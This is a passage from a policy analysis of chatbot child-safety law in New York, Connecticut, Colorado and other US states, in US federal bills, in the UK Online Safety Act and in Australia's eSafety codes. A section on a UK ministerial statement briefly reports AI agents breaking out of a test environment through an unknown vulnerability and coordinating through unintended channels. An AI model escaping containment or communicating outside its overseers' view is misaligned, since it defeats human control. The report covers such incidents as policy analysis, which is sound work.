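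The second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, is almost entirely about minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The text, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". Unlike California's definition, this one does not depend on whether the chatbot can meet social needs or sustain a relationship, so it almost certainly covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Chatbots for research and technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that can also discuss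 sports does not qualify.

The law lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature that operators may not offer to minors. Some concern self-harm, drug use, secrecy and sexual material, as in other states. Others apply to ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not suggest that it feels human emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, present anything as its personal opinion, flatter the user, or bring up the user's feelings unprompted. It also may not use information about health or other personal matters that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

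Under New York's statute, an assistant checking a 16-year-old's physics report can tell her "The conclusion does not follow from the measurements," but "I think your conclusion is weak" may count as a personal opinion. If she mentioned last week that she has dyslexia, the assistant cannot use that to adapt its explanation today, even with her parents' permission. In California, her parents could turn memory on. AFP's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026) quotes Hochul as saying at the signing that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" sensitive information about minors, but the statute restricts only what chatbots do with such information, not how long companies store it.

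New York also reverses the incentive that COPPA created. An operator may offer the listed features only if it has used a permitted method to check the user's age and does not know the user to be a minor. If it hasn't checked, it must give the user the restricted version, even if the user is an adult. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which opposed an earlier version of the bill, called this inconsistent with the bill's definition of a minor, which depends on the operator's actual knowledge. The two provisions can operate together, but the age check leaves the knowledge test with little practical effect.

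Until the attorney general issues rules, an operator can accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer at least two ways to check age, including one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to be kept.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The statute makes no allowance for reasonable precautions. It defines an unsafe feature as a design feature that generates the prohibited output "at any point" in an interaction. A company's best defence may be that a single compliment is not a design feature. The Raines, as plaintiffs, face the same distinction between a reply and a pattern. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies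 data protection, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

The attorney general can also ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The Raines want a similar order against OpenAI. It is unclear whether New York's version could be used against a frontier model, because the law does not directly prohibit companies from collecting minors' conversations or training on them.

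Tech:NYC, an industry group, complained of the law's "vague language" and said it could restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment to AFP. Common Sense Media called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country".

### Connecticut's abandoned "capable of" test

Connecticut enacted its law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026), and the chatbot provisions take effect in January 2027. Several lawyers have described the law as a ban on offering minors any companion chatbot that is foreseeably "capable of" certain harmful interactions. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warned in May that this might amount to a ban on chatbots for everyone under 18. Tobey and colleagues repeated the description in September.

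The statute contains no such test. The wording comes from an earlier version of the bill, which the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) summarised on April 2. That version also had penalties of $25,000 per violation and allowed families to sue for punitive damages. The Senate rewrote these provisions later that month. The office's analysis of the amended bill may have contributed to the confusion, because its heading still used the old wording.

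The change matters a great deal to developers because a model is capable of something if even one conversation could produce it. Suppose an assistant encourages disordered eating in one reply out of a million, and minors receive 20 million replies a day. Minors would then receive about 20 such replies a day, and the company could hardly deny that the model was capable of producing them. Under the April 2 version, offering the assistant to minors would have been illegal even before a child received such a reply. Under a test of reasonable measures, like the one in Adam's Law, compliance depends instead on how the company trained and tested the model, what filters it used, and how quickly it corrected failures.

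As in AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, the requirement that the capability be foreseeable would have given developers little protection. The more carefully a company tests its model, the more failures it finds, and the harder it is to call the next one unforeseeable. The strict test would spare families from having to prove which precautions were reasonable in a field where the companies have most of the expertise. But with current models, the surest way to comply would be to exclude minors.

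As enacted, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) requires measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. The list includes encouraging self-harm, romantic interaction, excessive praise intended to prolong a conversation, and simulating loneliness when a child wants to leave. This standard is much easier to meet, possibly too easy. Few settled industry standards exist for excessive praise, and a company judged by industry standards can point to its competitors even where a court applying a test of reasonable care could find the entire industry careless.

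Connecticut's rules for minors bind only operators that know or have reason to think a user is a minor, and the state does not require age checks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) suggests that this standard may require companies to consider contextual signals. A child's mention of her school grade would probably be enough to trigger the rules, but it is unclear whether it would be enough under COPPA's actual-knowledge test.

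Connecticut defines a companion more narrowly than New York does, because the system must be able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Connecticut's law also excludes companies that supply a model to another business, unless they alone determine how that business presents it to users. A frontier developer would therefore be responsible for its own assistant but usually not for a companion app that another company built on its model.

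The enacted text lets only the attorney general enforce the rules for minors, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wrote shortly before the signing that families could sue over violations.

### Colorado's duty to estimate age

Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 29, 2026, takes a middle position on age. From January 2027, operators must use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate every user's age (Colorado General Assembly, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, 2026). Most of the protections for minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. If a reasonable method mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, the operator has probably complied, even though the child gets the adult version. It is less clear whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor when its software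 estimates a 60% chance that the user is under 18.

For known minors, operators must take "technically feasible" measures to prevent explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and they may not offer points or rewards for using the chatbot. Technical feasibility could prove a stricter standard than reasonableness. For example, an operator could feasibly block every conversation about feelings, but that would also stop a teenager from discussing a quarrel with a friend. For users of all ages, the act requires operators to have a protocol for talk of suicide or self-harm and to report on it annually to the attorney general.

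The attorney general chose to write rules for the act without being required to, as the law firm Seyfarth explains. The August 11 draft covers chatbots and a separate Colorado law on automated decisions. It is meant to clarify operators' duties and what the annual report must contain. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing for October 26.

The act covers systems that "primarily" simulate human conversation, and the dispute over that wording could matter more to frontier developers than anything in the annual report. Seyfarth reads the act as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots. NetChoice asked the state to exclude general-purpose productivity tools and coding assistants, arguing that the act is mainly about companion services. Companies already market their assistants as productivity tools, so an exclusion worded that way could exempt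 the most widely used chatbots.

### The remaining states

All twelve states require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and require operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The other eight add various duties, shown here mainly using the comparison by Tobey and colleagues.

| State and bill | In force | Distinctive provision |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, SB 540 | 2027 | Age estimation, in proportion to the risk that users reach sexually explicit features |
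| Hawaii, SB 3001 | Already | No exception for business chatbots |
| Idaho, S 1297 | 2027 | Covers any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with some exceptions |
| Iowa, SF 2417 | 2027 | Coverage as broad as Idaho's; limits on maximising children's engagement |
| Nebraska, LB 525 | 2027 | Coverage as broad as Idaho's; tools for parents |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | 2027 | Clinical best practices for users who remain suicidal after a referral |
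| Rhode Island, S 2195 | 2027 | No additional duties towards minors |
| Washington, HB 2225 | 2027 | Operators must stop chatbots from claiming to be human to users of any age |

Industry groups do not oppose all of these laws. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, praised Nebraska's law for striking "an appropriate balance" (Mackie, 2026, *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI*). Stokes warned that broader requirements could lead companies to block minors entirely.

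### Federal attempts to stop state AI laws

Congress can pass a law that expressly preempts, or displaces, state laws. Courts can also set aside a state law if a company cannot comply with both it and a federal law. A president cannot preempt state laws by executive order alone.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. A proposed Senate compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety, but only if they did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Critics argued that this condition could defeat the exemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

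President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some broadband funding for states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. It also told White House advisers to draft a federal law preempting state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The draft was to exempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, but the order did not expressly extend this exception to the lawsuits or the funding conditions.

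In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, the White House described the exception more narrowly. It asked Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws while letting states enforce generally applicable laws that protect children, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A statute written specifically for chatbots might not count as generally applicable. If Congress adopted that wording, Florida could probably still sue OpenAI for deceiving parents, but New York might lose its ban on flattery. The White House also called for federal age assurance requirements and safeguards against self-harm and sexual exploitation on AI services that minors are likely to use.

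States have continued to legislate. At the end of October, Levy reported that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that Trump had warned states not to regulate it. Unless Congress acts, the exception for child safety laws remains mostly a political signal about which state laws the administration will tolerate.

### Has the exception changed what legislators write?

If only child safety laws are likely to survive preemption, a legislator who wants to regulate AI has a reason to present a bill as a child safety measure. *On AI and Children*, an essay in Hyperdimensional by the former White House adviser Dean Ball, argues that some political actors already see child safety as "a useful entry point" for a broader campaign against AI. Ball does not name them or attribute their behaviour to preemption.

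Connecticut is the most suggestive example. In 2025 a general AI bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate but failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it. In 2026 the state passed SB 5, titled "An Act Concerning Online Safety". Its 39 sections cover companion chatbots and children's social media, as well as hiring software, layoff notices and AI subscriptions. One section protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons.

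The Future of Privacy Forum's account suggests a different motive, however. Lamont feared that the 2025 bill would hamper innovation, and the 2026 bill replaced its comprehensive framework with narrower duties. Those changes could explain why the 2026 bill succeeded, even if the federal exception played no part. The bill's title also wouldn't offer much protection, because a court would probably consider each section separately, and a rule about reporting biological weapons risks has little to do with child safety.

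New York's bill also changed its name. The original title, in the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, referred to chatbots. The final title refers to AI companions, which makes the law sound narrower than it is, because it still covers general-purpose assistants. The bill was about minors from the start, so the new name does not show a move towards child safety. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes a broader shift in that year's session from regulating AI developers to regulating uses, but those uses included pricing and employment as well as companions.

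The timing also makes it hard to confirm that the exception led legislators to recast other AI bills as child safety bills. New York's first law and California's SB 243 both came before the executive order, as did most of the early lawsuits over teenagers' deaths. Those deaths gave legislators a strong reason to act regardless of the exception. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026, and Colorado rewrote its law on automated decisions, although neither could rely on the exception. The exception may still have made child safety bills easier to defend.

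### The GUARD Act

The GUARD Act, the strictest prominent bill in Congress, would bar minors from AI companions. Its sponsors include Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. The bill would require everyone who uses a companion to have an account and prove that they are an adult. Companies could not accept a birthdate or the user's own word as proof, but they could rely on age information from an operating system or app store account. Federal and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and the bill as introduced in October 2025 set fines of up to $100,000.

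The bill's first version covered any chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. Hinduja recounts that in April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee adopted a narrower definition from its chairman, Chuck Grassley. The bill went on the Senate's calendar on May 11 and was still there in early August. A House version, introduced on the day of the committee's vote, kept the broader language, so the two chambers would have to agree on a definition before the bill could become law.

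Common Sense Media has endorsed the GUARD Act. Andy Jun of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes heavy technology regulation, told Mackie that it would be "a full ban" on minors' use of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and would violate their First Amendment right to receive information. Whether it is a full ban depends on how the bill defines the chatbots it covers. Under the committee's version, a company might keep an assistant open to teenagers by training it to avoid warmth and deflect emotional disclosures. Teenagers could still use it for algebra, but it would respond coldly if they came to it for emotional help.

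Hinduja would narrow the definition by requiring a chatbot to meet both branches instead of either one. He also argues, citing Adam Raine's case, that a law should address how a model behaves late in a long conversation, whatever the type of product.

The bill would penalise companies whose chatbots push minors towards self-harm, but Mackie points out that it does not require a chatbot to do anything when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. Mackie cites the contrasting case of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who told a chatbot about such thoughts 55 times before her death. It never directed her to crisis support, and her parents are suing Character.AI. A working age check would have kept her off the app, but federal law would not guarantee a crisis response for a child who got past it.

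Two other federal bills would let minors keep using chatbots. The CHATBOT Act would let parents monitor their children's conversations, and Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would require privacy safeguards but not age verification. Jun considers both more measured than the GUARD Act but objects that they allow private lawsuits, which he thinks would tempt people to bait chatbots into breaking the law.

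## The UK Online Safety Act and the chatbots it left out

While American states were writing separate chatbot laws, Britain already had a national online safety law and a single regulator, Ofcom, to enforce it. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, but work on it had begun much earlier and it was not designed for chatbots. In 2026 ministers promised to bring all chatbots under the Act and took powers to do so, but their first big set of regulations deals with social media.

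### Who has duties under the Act

The Act applies mainly to user-to-user services, which let people share messages, images or other material with each other, and search services, which let people search more than one website or database. Companies that run these services must assess the risk of users finding illegal content on them and take steps to reduce that risk. The government estimates that the Act covers at least 100,000 services, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*.

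A company has further duties if children are likely to use its service. *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance* (Griffiths, 2026), an open letter from Ofcom, reminds companies that they must assess the risks to children, follow Ofcom's codes of practice or adopt equally effective measures, and keep records of what they have done.

Companies that publish pornography must use "highly effective" age assurance, a much stricter standard than asking for a birthdate. Ofcom can fine companies that breach the Act up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

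### One model in five products

Suppose a developer offers the same model to the public in five ways.

| Product | Position under the Act | What the duties cover |
|---|---|---|
| A private chat app that cannot search the web or generate pornography | Outside | Nothing |
| The same app with web search | Search service | Search results; probably not text the model composes |
| An app where users publish their own chatbot characters | User-to-user service | The published characters; private replies are disputed |
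| A chatbot inside a social network | Part of a user-to-user service | Generated material that users share |
| A private chat app that can generate pornography | Pornography provider | Age checks |

The first row follows Ofcom's test for chatbots that fall outside the Act. Most leading assistants do not belong in that row because they can search the web. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (2026), by Rei-Anderson, a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, gives ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity as examples. Even when the Act covers a company, it may not cover most of what the company's chatbot writes.

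A search service's illegal content duties cover material that a user may encounter in search results, which the Act defines as content presented "in response to a search request made by the user". Rei-Anderson doubts that this definition includes text the model generates. Even the web pages a chatbot finds may not count, since the chatbot makes the search request on the user's behalf.

If a 14-year-old asks an assistant about extreme dieting and it links to a website that encourages it, the company may have a duty under the Act to deal with that result. If the model gives the same advice from its training, the company probably has no such duty, even though the child reads the same words.

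Apps with user-made characters raise a similar problem. In November 2024 Ofcom wrote that an app such as Character.AI, where users can publish chatbots for others, is a user-to-user service, and that anything those chatbots generate is regulated as "user-generated content". Rei-Anderson questions the second claim, because the Act's definition covers only content that another user may encounter. On that reading, the Act would apply to a character's public description but not to the private conversations at issue in Megan Garcia's lawsuit.

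The European Commission has also classified a chatbot as a search engine. It designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after OpenAI declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. According to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026), OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks by January 2027, including risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing. These duties cover the effects of the whole service, so they may be easier to apply to a model's own words than Britain's rules on search results.

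### Why Ofcom investigated X but not the Grok app

The gap became a political problem in January 2026, after people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. Grok was available inside the social network X and as a separate app. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, but in early February it decided not to investigate xAI over the separate app.

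The decision follows from the structure of the Act, which mainly regulates the distribution of content and so can treat identical images differently. When someone posts a generated image on X, other users can see it, and X has duties to reduce the risk and remove illegal material. When someone generates the same image in a private app, no other user of that app encounters it. If the person then posts it on another website, the duties fall on that website.

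Because Grok's terms allowed pornography, xAI had a duty to check users' ages, and Ofcom continued to examine whether its checks were good enough. Age checks could keep children from generating sexual images but would not stop an adult who passes from generating a fake nude of a classmate or colleague.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, was reportedly investigating both X and xAI under data protection law, which applies whether or not a service is a social network or search engine. Rei-Anderson cites this alternative as a reason for the government not to rush to extend the Online Safety Act.

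### The promise and the two new powers

The government announced its response in mid-February. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that ministers could require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. The government also promised a consultation on children's wellbeing online, covering possible restrictions on their use of chatbots.

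Two Acts followed at the end of April. Both add powers to the Online Safety Act for ministers to make regulations, which Parliament can approve or reject but usually cannot amend. Making regulations is much faster than passing a new Act, but it gives Parliament less control over the details.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added section 216A. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content or from people using AI to commit or facilitate certain serious offences. The power applies to any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so ministers could use it to regulate the private chat app in the first row of the table. The same Act makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into nude images.

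Section 216A covers only what is illegal. Intentionally encouraging suicide is already a crime, so Stephenson Harwood slightly oversimplifies when it gives material that encourages self-harm or suicide as an example of content that can be dangerous without being illegal. But intent is hard to establish when a model produces the words and nobody at the company wanted it to. Much of the behaviour that worries American legislators is plainly legal, such as flattery, claims to have feelings and attempts to prolong a conversation.

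The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 partly fills that gap. It added section 214A, which lets ministers require specified services to keep out children below a certain age, or to restrict their access to particular features. Ministers could, for example, impose time limits or curfews. The Act also lets them change the age at which children can consent to the use of their data, currently 13, and set a different age for chatbots than for other services.

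Neither power clearly lets ministers control what a company's chatbot says to a child when the content is legal. Ministers might achieve some of this by treating memory or a romantic persona as a "feature" and denying it to under-16s. A ban on disproportionate praise, like the one in Adam's Law, would be much harder to write as a restriction on access.

### Illegal content duties without any posts

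If ministers use section 216A, they will have to decide what an illegal content duty means for a generative model. A social network can respond to complaints, remove posts and suspend their authors. It can also use hash-matching, which compares uploaded files with a database of known illegal images. Ofcom has pushed several file-sharing services to adopt this method or block British users.

Most of these measures have little effect on a chatbot. It creates the illegal image only when someone asks for it, so the image will not match one in a database. Removing the image achieves little if the user has already saved it, and the user is unlikely to complain about an image they requested.

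A chatbot company would therefore have to act earlier. It could remove abuse material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run a second system that checks each prompt, and each reply before the user sees it. It could also test the model before release to see how easily users can get around these measures. Such measures look more like product safety than content moderation, and they would affect how a company trains a frontier model as well as how it runs an app.

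Lawyers disagree about whether the Online Safety Act could support such duties. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons thinks chatbots would probably need their own rules, because the existing ones are designed for social media and search. Fava worries that this would complicate an Act that is already too prescriptive, and would prefer laws that set objectives and let companies decide how to meet them.

Rei-Anderson is more doubtful. The Act requires companies to consider their "algorithms" and how easily, quickly and widely content may be "disseminated". It uses "algorithm" 22 times without defining it, but the reference to dissemination suggests that Parliament meant the systems that choose which posts people see. Rei-Anderson also warns that checking every conversation for illegal material could compromise users' privacy, and that a platform such as Hugging Face might have to examine each model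 it hosts.

The Act's architects are more optimistic about the law than about Ofcom, the regulator. Jeremy Wright, the minister in charge when the government published its original proposals, defended the Act's duty of care model to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November. A duty of care requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm without a fixed list of measures. Wright argued that any list of dos and don'ts would be out of date almost as soon as it was finished. In the same session, recorded in the committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the law professor Lorna Woods observed that Ofcom's codes concentrate on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as takedown systems and age checks.

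Damian Collins, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examined the draft law, told the Lords that Ofcom denies that companies have a proactive duty to scan for illegal content. Collins thinks this is wrong because the Act requires companies to prevent access to such content. The dispute matters more for chatbots than for social networks because a duty that begins with a complaint would rarely apply to a private conversation, while a proactive duty could require companies to check every reply.

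Wright makes a good argument for flexible duties, particularly for a technology that changes this fast. But if Woods is right about how Ofcom behaves, regulations that merely add chatbots to the Act might change very little. Ministers would probably have to spell out what companies must do with their models, even if that adds the complexity Fava wants to avoid.

Ofcom's record so far also suggests caution about what the Act can achieve. The committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the child safety duties took effect. Wright replied that harms may be multiplying as fast as companies address them. Woods thought it was too early to judge because enforcement had barely begun. Lewis Silkin, reviewing the summer's enforcement, gave the example of a £700,000 fine against a pornography site for inadequate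 age checks, a far simpler case than one about a language model.

### The under-16 social media ban

The consultation ran from March to May and drew more than 116,000 responses, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s*. Nine in ten parents backed a ban on social media for under-16s. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) reports that two-thirds of young people agreed that under-16s should be barred from at least some platforms.

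On June 15 the government announced a ban modelled on Australia's. Hours before Starmer was due to set out the plans, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* that they would extend beyond social media. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister over the summer and kept the timetable.

The regulations reached Parliament on December 8, and the ban is due to start on May 26, 2027. DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026) says it will apply to platforms that let users view other people's content and that have either an infinite feed or certain "persuasive features", such as likes and recommendation algorithms, alongside prominent ways to interact with other users. The government expects the list to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, X, Reddit and Discord. Ofcom will publish the final list in May.

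An ordinary assistant does not meet that test, because its user sees only the chatbot's replies. The ban will still remove some chatbots from under-16s, who will lose My AI along with Snapchat, even though the ICO spent months making Snap assess the chatbot's risks to teenagers. They will also lose Grok inside X, but these rules do not cover the separate Grok app. A companion app could fall under the ban if it offered an infinite feed of characters made by other users.

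*Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) notes that the ban will not cover a platform that replaces its infinite feed and drops the other listed features. Anna Sabine, the Liberal Democrats' culture spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and warned that children would move to smaller and potentially more harmful platforms. Children could also spend more time with chatbots, which Ofcom found that children and adults already use for companionship. The government's design test does not address that shift, because a chatbot can hold a child's attention without a feed or likes.

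Separate measures for chatbots are less advanced. Griffiths wrote in August that the government intended to stop under-18s from using chatbot services that "primarily offer sexualised content". The word "primarily" would exclude a general-purpose assistant that produces sexual material only when a user asks for it, so this rule might not cover Grok either. DCMS's fact sheet also mentions mandatory breaks, apparently for children who use chatbots.

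| Measure | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of user-to-user services, search services and pornography providers | In force |
| Crime of making or supplying nudification tools | Enacted in April 2026 |
| Extending the Online Safety Act to illegal content from any chatbot | Power that needs regulations |
| Restricting children's access to chatbots or their features | Power that needs regulations |
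| Changing the age of consent for data use, including for chatbots alone | Power that needs regulations |
| Under-16 social media ban | Regulations before Parliament; planned start May 26, 2027 |
| Limits on livestreaming and contact with strangers for under-16s | Announced; regulations promised by May 2027 |
| Keeping under-18s out of mainly sexual chatbots | Announced |
| Mandatory breaks | Announced |

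DCMS has promised other regulations by May 2027 that would set default overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds and stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to people without accounts. It did not give that deadline for the chatbot measures. The February promise to cover every chatbot remains unfulfilled until ministers use section 216A.

### Child safety and superintelligence on the same afternoon

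On September 8, 2026, the House of Commons discussed children's online safety and then artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Only the first discussion began with a government statement. Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said that Apple and Google had offered new protections to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, but that these did not go far enough. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records the government's commitments to introduce a law requiring major technology companies to build protections into devices, and to require apps used by children to prevent them from accessing or sharing nudity.

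Nandy made the first commitment conditional, since the government would reconsider the need for a law if the companies solved the problem themselves. The second could affect frontier developers directly, because an assistant that children use and that can generate images seems to be such an app, whether or not the Online Safety Act covers it.

The next item was a bill from Alex Sobel, a backbench Labour MP, that would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives backbenchers a short slot to argue for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

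The government said a ban was not the "right approach" but did not rule out narrower measures on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill and use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

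A day before Sobel's speech, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, had set out the government's own plans for frontier AI in a written statement. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) described incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent had used an unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated over several days through channels nobody had meant them to have.

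Narayan committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to help the government respond to incidents involving agents. He promised more security guidance and said ministers would consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous systems. The AI Security Institute would continue to work with developers before they release models. The statement created no new legal duty for developers and did not commit the government to legislate on model safety.

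This contrasts with Nandy's statement. To protect children from nude images, the government was prepared to legislate against two of the world's largest companies after giving them three months to act. After agents had escaped their test environments, it mainly offered funding, research and advice. Narayan explained this by saying that existing security practices would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, but that could equally support a law requiring companies to follow those practices.

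Part of the difference comes from the government's general policy. In a written answer to Lord Goldsmith on September 28, the Foreign Office's Lord Wood said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Goldsmith and Wood's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That policy suits a chatbot on a child's phone, where Ofcom and the ICO already have some authority. It does much less about a model that causes harm before the public can use it, and all the incidents Narayan described happened in testing or development.

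## Australia's codes for AI companions and its under-16 social media rule

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which Britain is copying, does not apply to ordinary chatbots, but two lesser-known measures do. Since March 9, 2026, companies that offer AI companions and other chatbots in Australia have had to follow industry-drafted codes on pornography, violence and self-harm. In November 2026, Australia's Parliament added a duty of care for online services, with a provision on chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces all three.

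| | Minimum age for social media | Age-Restricted Material Codes | Digital Duty of Care Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 10, 2025 | March 9, 2026 for AI services | Passed November 25, 2026; first powers in effect by early December |
| Does it cover chatbots? | Only inside a covered platform | Yes, with duties that depend on risk | Yes |
| Main requirement | Reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | Prevent the chatbot from generating certain material, or check users' ages | Assess and reduce foreseeable harms |
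| Maximum penalty | A$49.5 million | A$49.5 million, for disobeying a direction to comply | Potentially billions of dollars |

### Why the account rule leaves chatbots out

The minimum age law requires certain social media platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having an account (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 39, 2024-25*, 2024). Children under 16 can still view whatever a platform shows to people who have not logged in.

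Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024), whether a platform is covered depends on social interaction between users. A teenager who talks to ChatGPT is not interacting with another user. The communications minister adopted further rules in March 2026. They exempt services with none of a set of features that may present risks to children, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety (Age-Restricted Social Media Platforms) Amendment Rules 2026 enters into force*.

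Like the British plan, the rule applies to chatbots inside covered platforms, such as Snapchat's My AI. But a 15-year-old who loses a Snapchat account can still open a companion app whose characters are designed for romance.

### How the codes sort AI services

The Age-Restricted Material Codes fill part of that gap. Technology companies drafted the nine codes under the Online Safety Act of 2021, and eSafety registered them after deciding that they gave the community appropriate safeguards. They cover chatbots, social media, messaging, games, search engines, app stores and pornography sites. According to eSafety's factsheet *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, they mainly concern pornography, high-impact violence, and content that instructs people in self-harm, suicide or disordered eating.

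The strictest duties apply to the services where children are most likely to encounter age-restricted material. An AI service must check ages if it is "capable of generating age-restricted material without appropriate safeguards". An operator can therefore either prevent its chatbot from generating this material for anyone or use age checks to limit it to adults. Companion chatbots must also provide crisis and mental health information.

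The codes burden general-purpose assistants less than companion apps because the leading developers already train their assistants to refuse most requests for pornography or for instructions on self-harm, and can argue that these refusals are appropriate safeguards. The developer of a companion app that sells erotic role-play cannot make that argument. The codes can treat the two apps differently even if they run on the same model, because they regulate the service the public receives.

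An assistant can lose its lighter treatment under the codes. For example, OpenAI would have to check users' ages if it offered Australian adults the erotica that Altman promised in October 2025. The codes do not prescribe a method or require government identification, so a developer could use age prediction or estimate age from a photograph if it considered the method appropriate for its service.

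The codes address emotional dependence much less. A chatbot could tell a lonely 12-year-old every night that it missed her without generating anything the classification scheme restricts to adults. California's list of fourteen prohibited behaviours, as written, would protect that child far more.

Enforcement is also gentler than in New York, where a single prohibited reply might count as a violation. eSafety says it will pursue systemic failures rather than individual incidents, so a developer whose filter occasionally fails faces little risk of a penalty. eSafety can direct a company to comply, and the maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies if the company breaches that direction. A developer that never built a filter therefore has a chance to build one before it is fined.

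The distinction between assistants and companions may not last. eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant has said that the lines between them are starting to blur as their features converge. A risk-based test can handle this better than one based on product labels, but only for the kinds of harm the codes name.

### What eSafety found at four companion companies

eSafety had begun questioning companion companies before the codes applied to them. On October 16, 2025, it sent legal notices to Character Technologies, Chai Research, Chub AI and Glimpse.AI, which makes the companion app Nomi. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* explains that such notices make a company report on how it meets the Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards. A company that ignores a notice can face a civil penalty.

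The regulator published its summary of the answers in March 2026. None of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on users to state their own age when signing up, or on app store ratings.

| Company | Other gaps that eSafety reported | What the company did after the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | None in the published list | Introduced age assurance for Australian users in early 2026; removed chat for under-18s |
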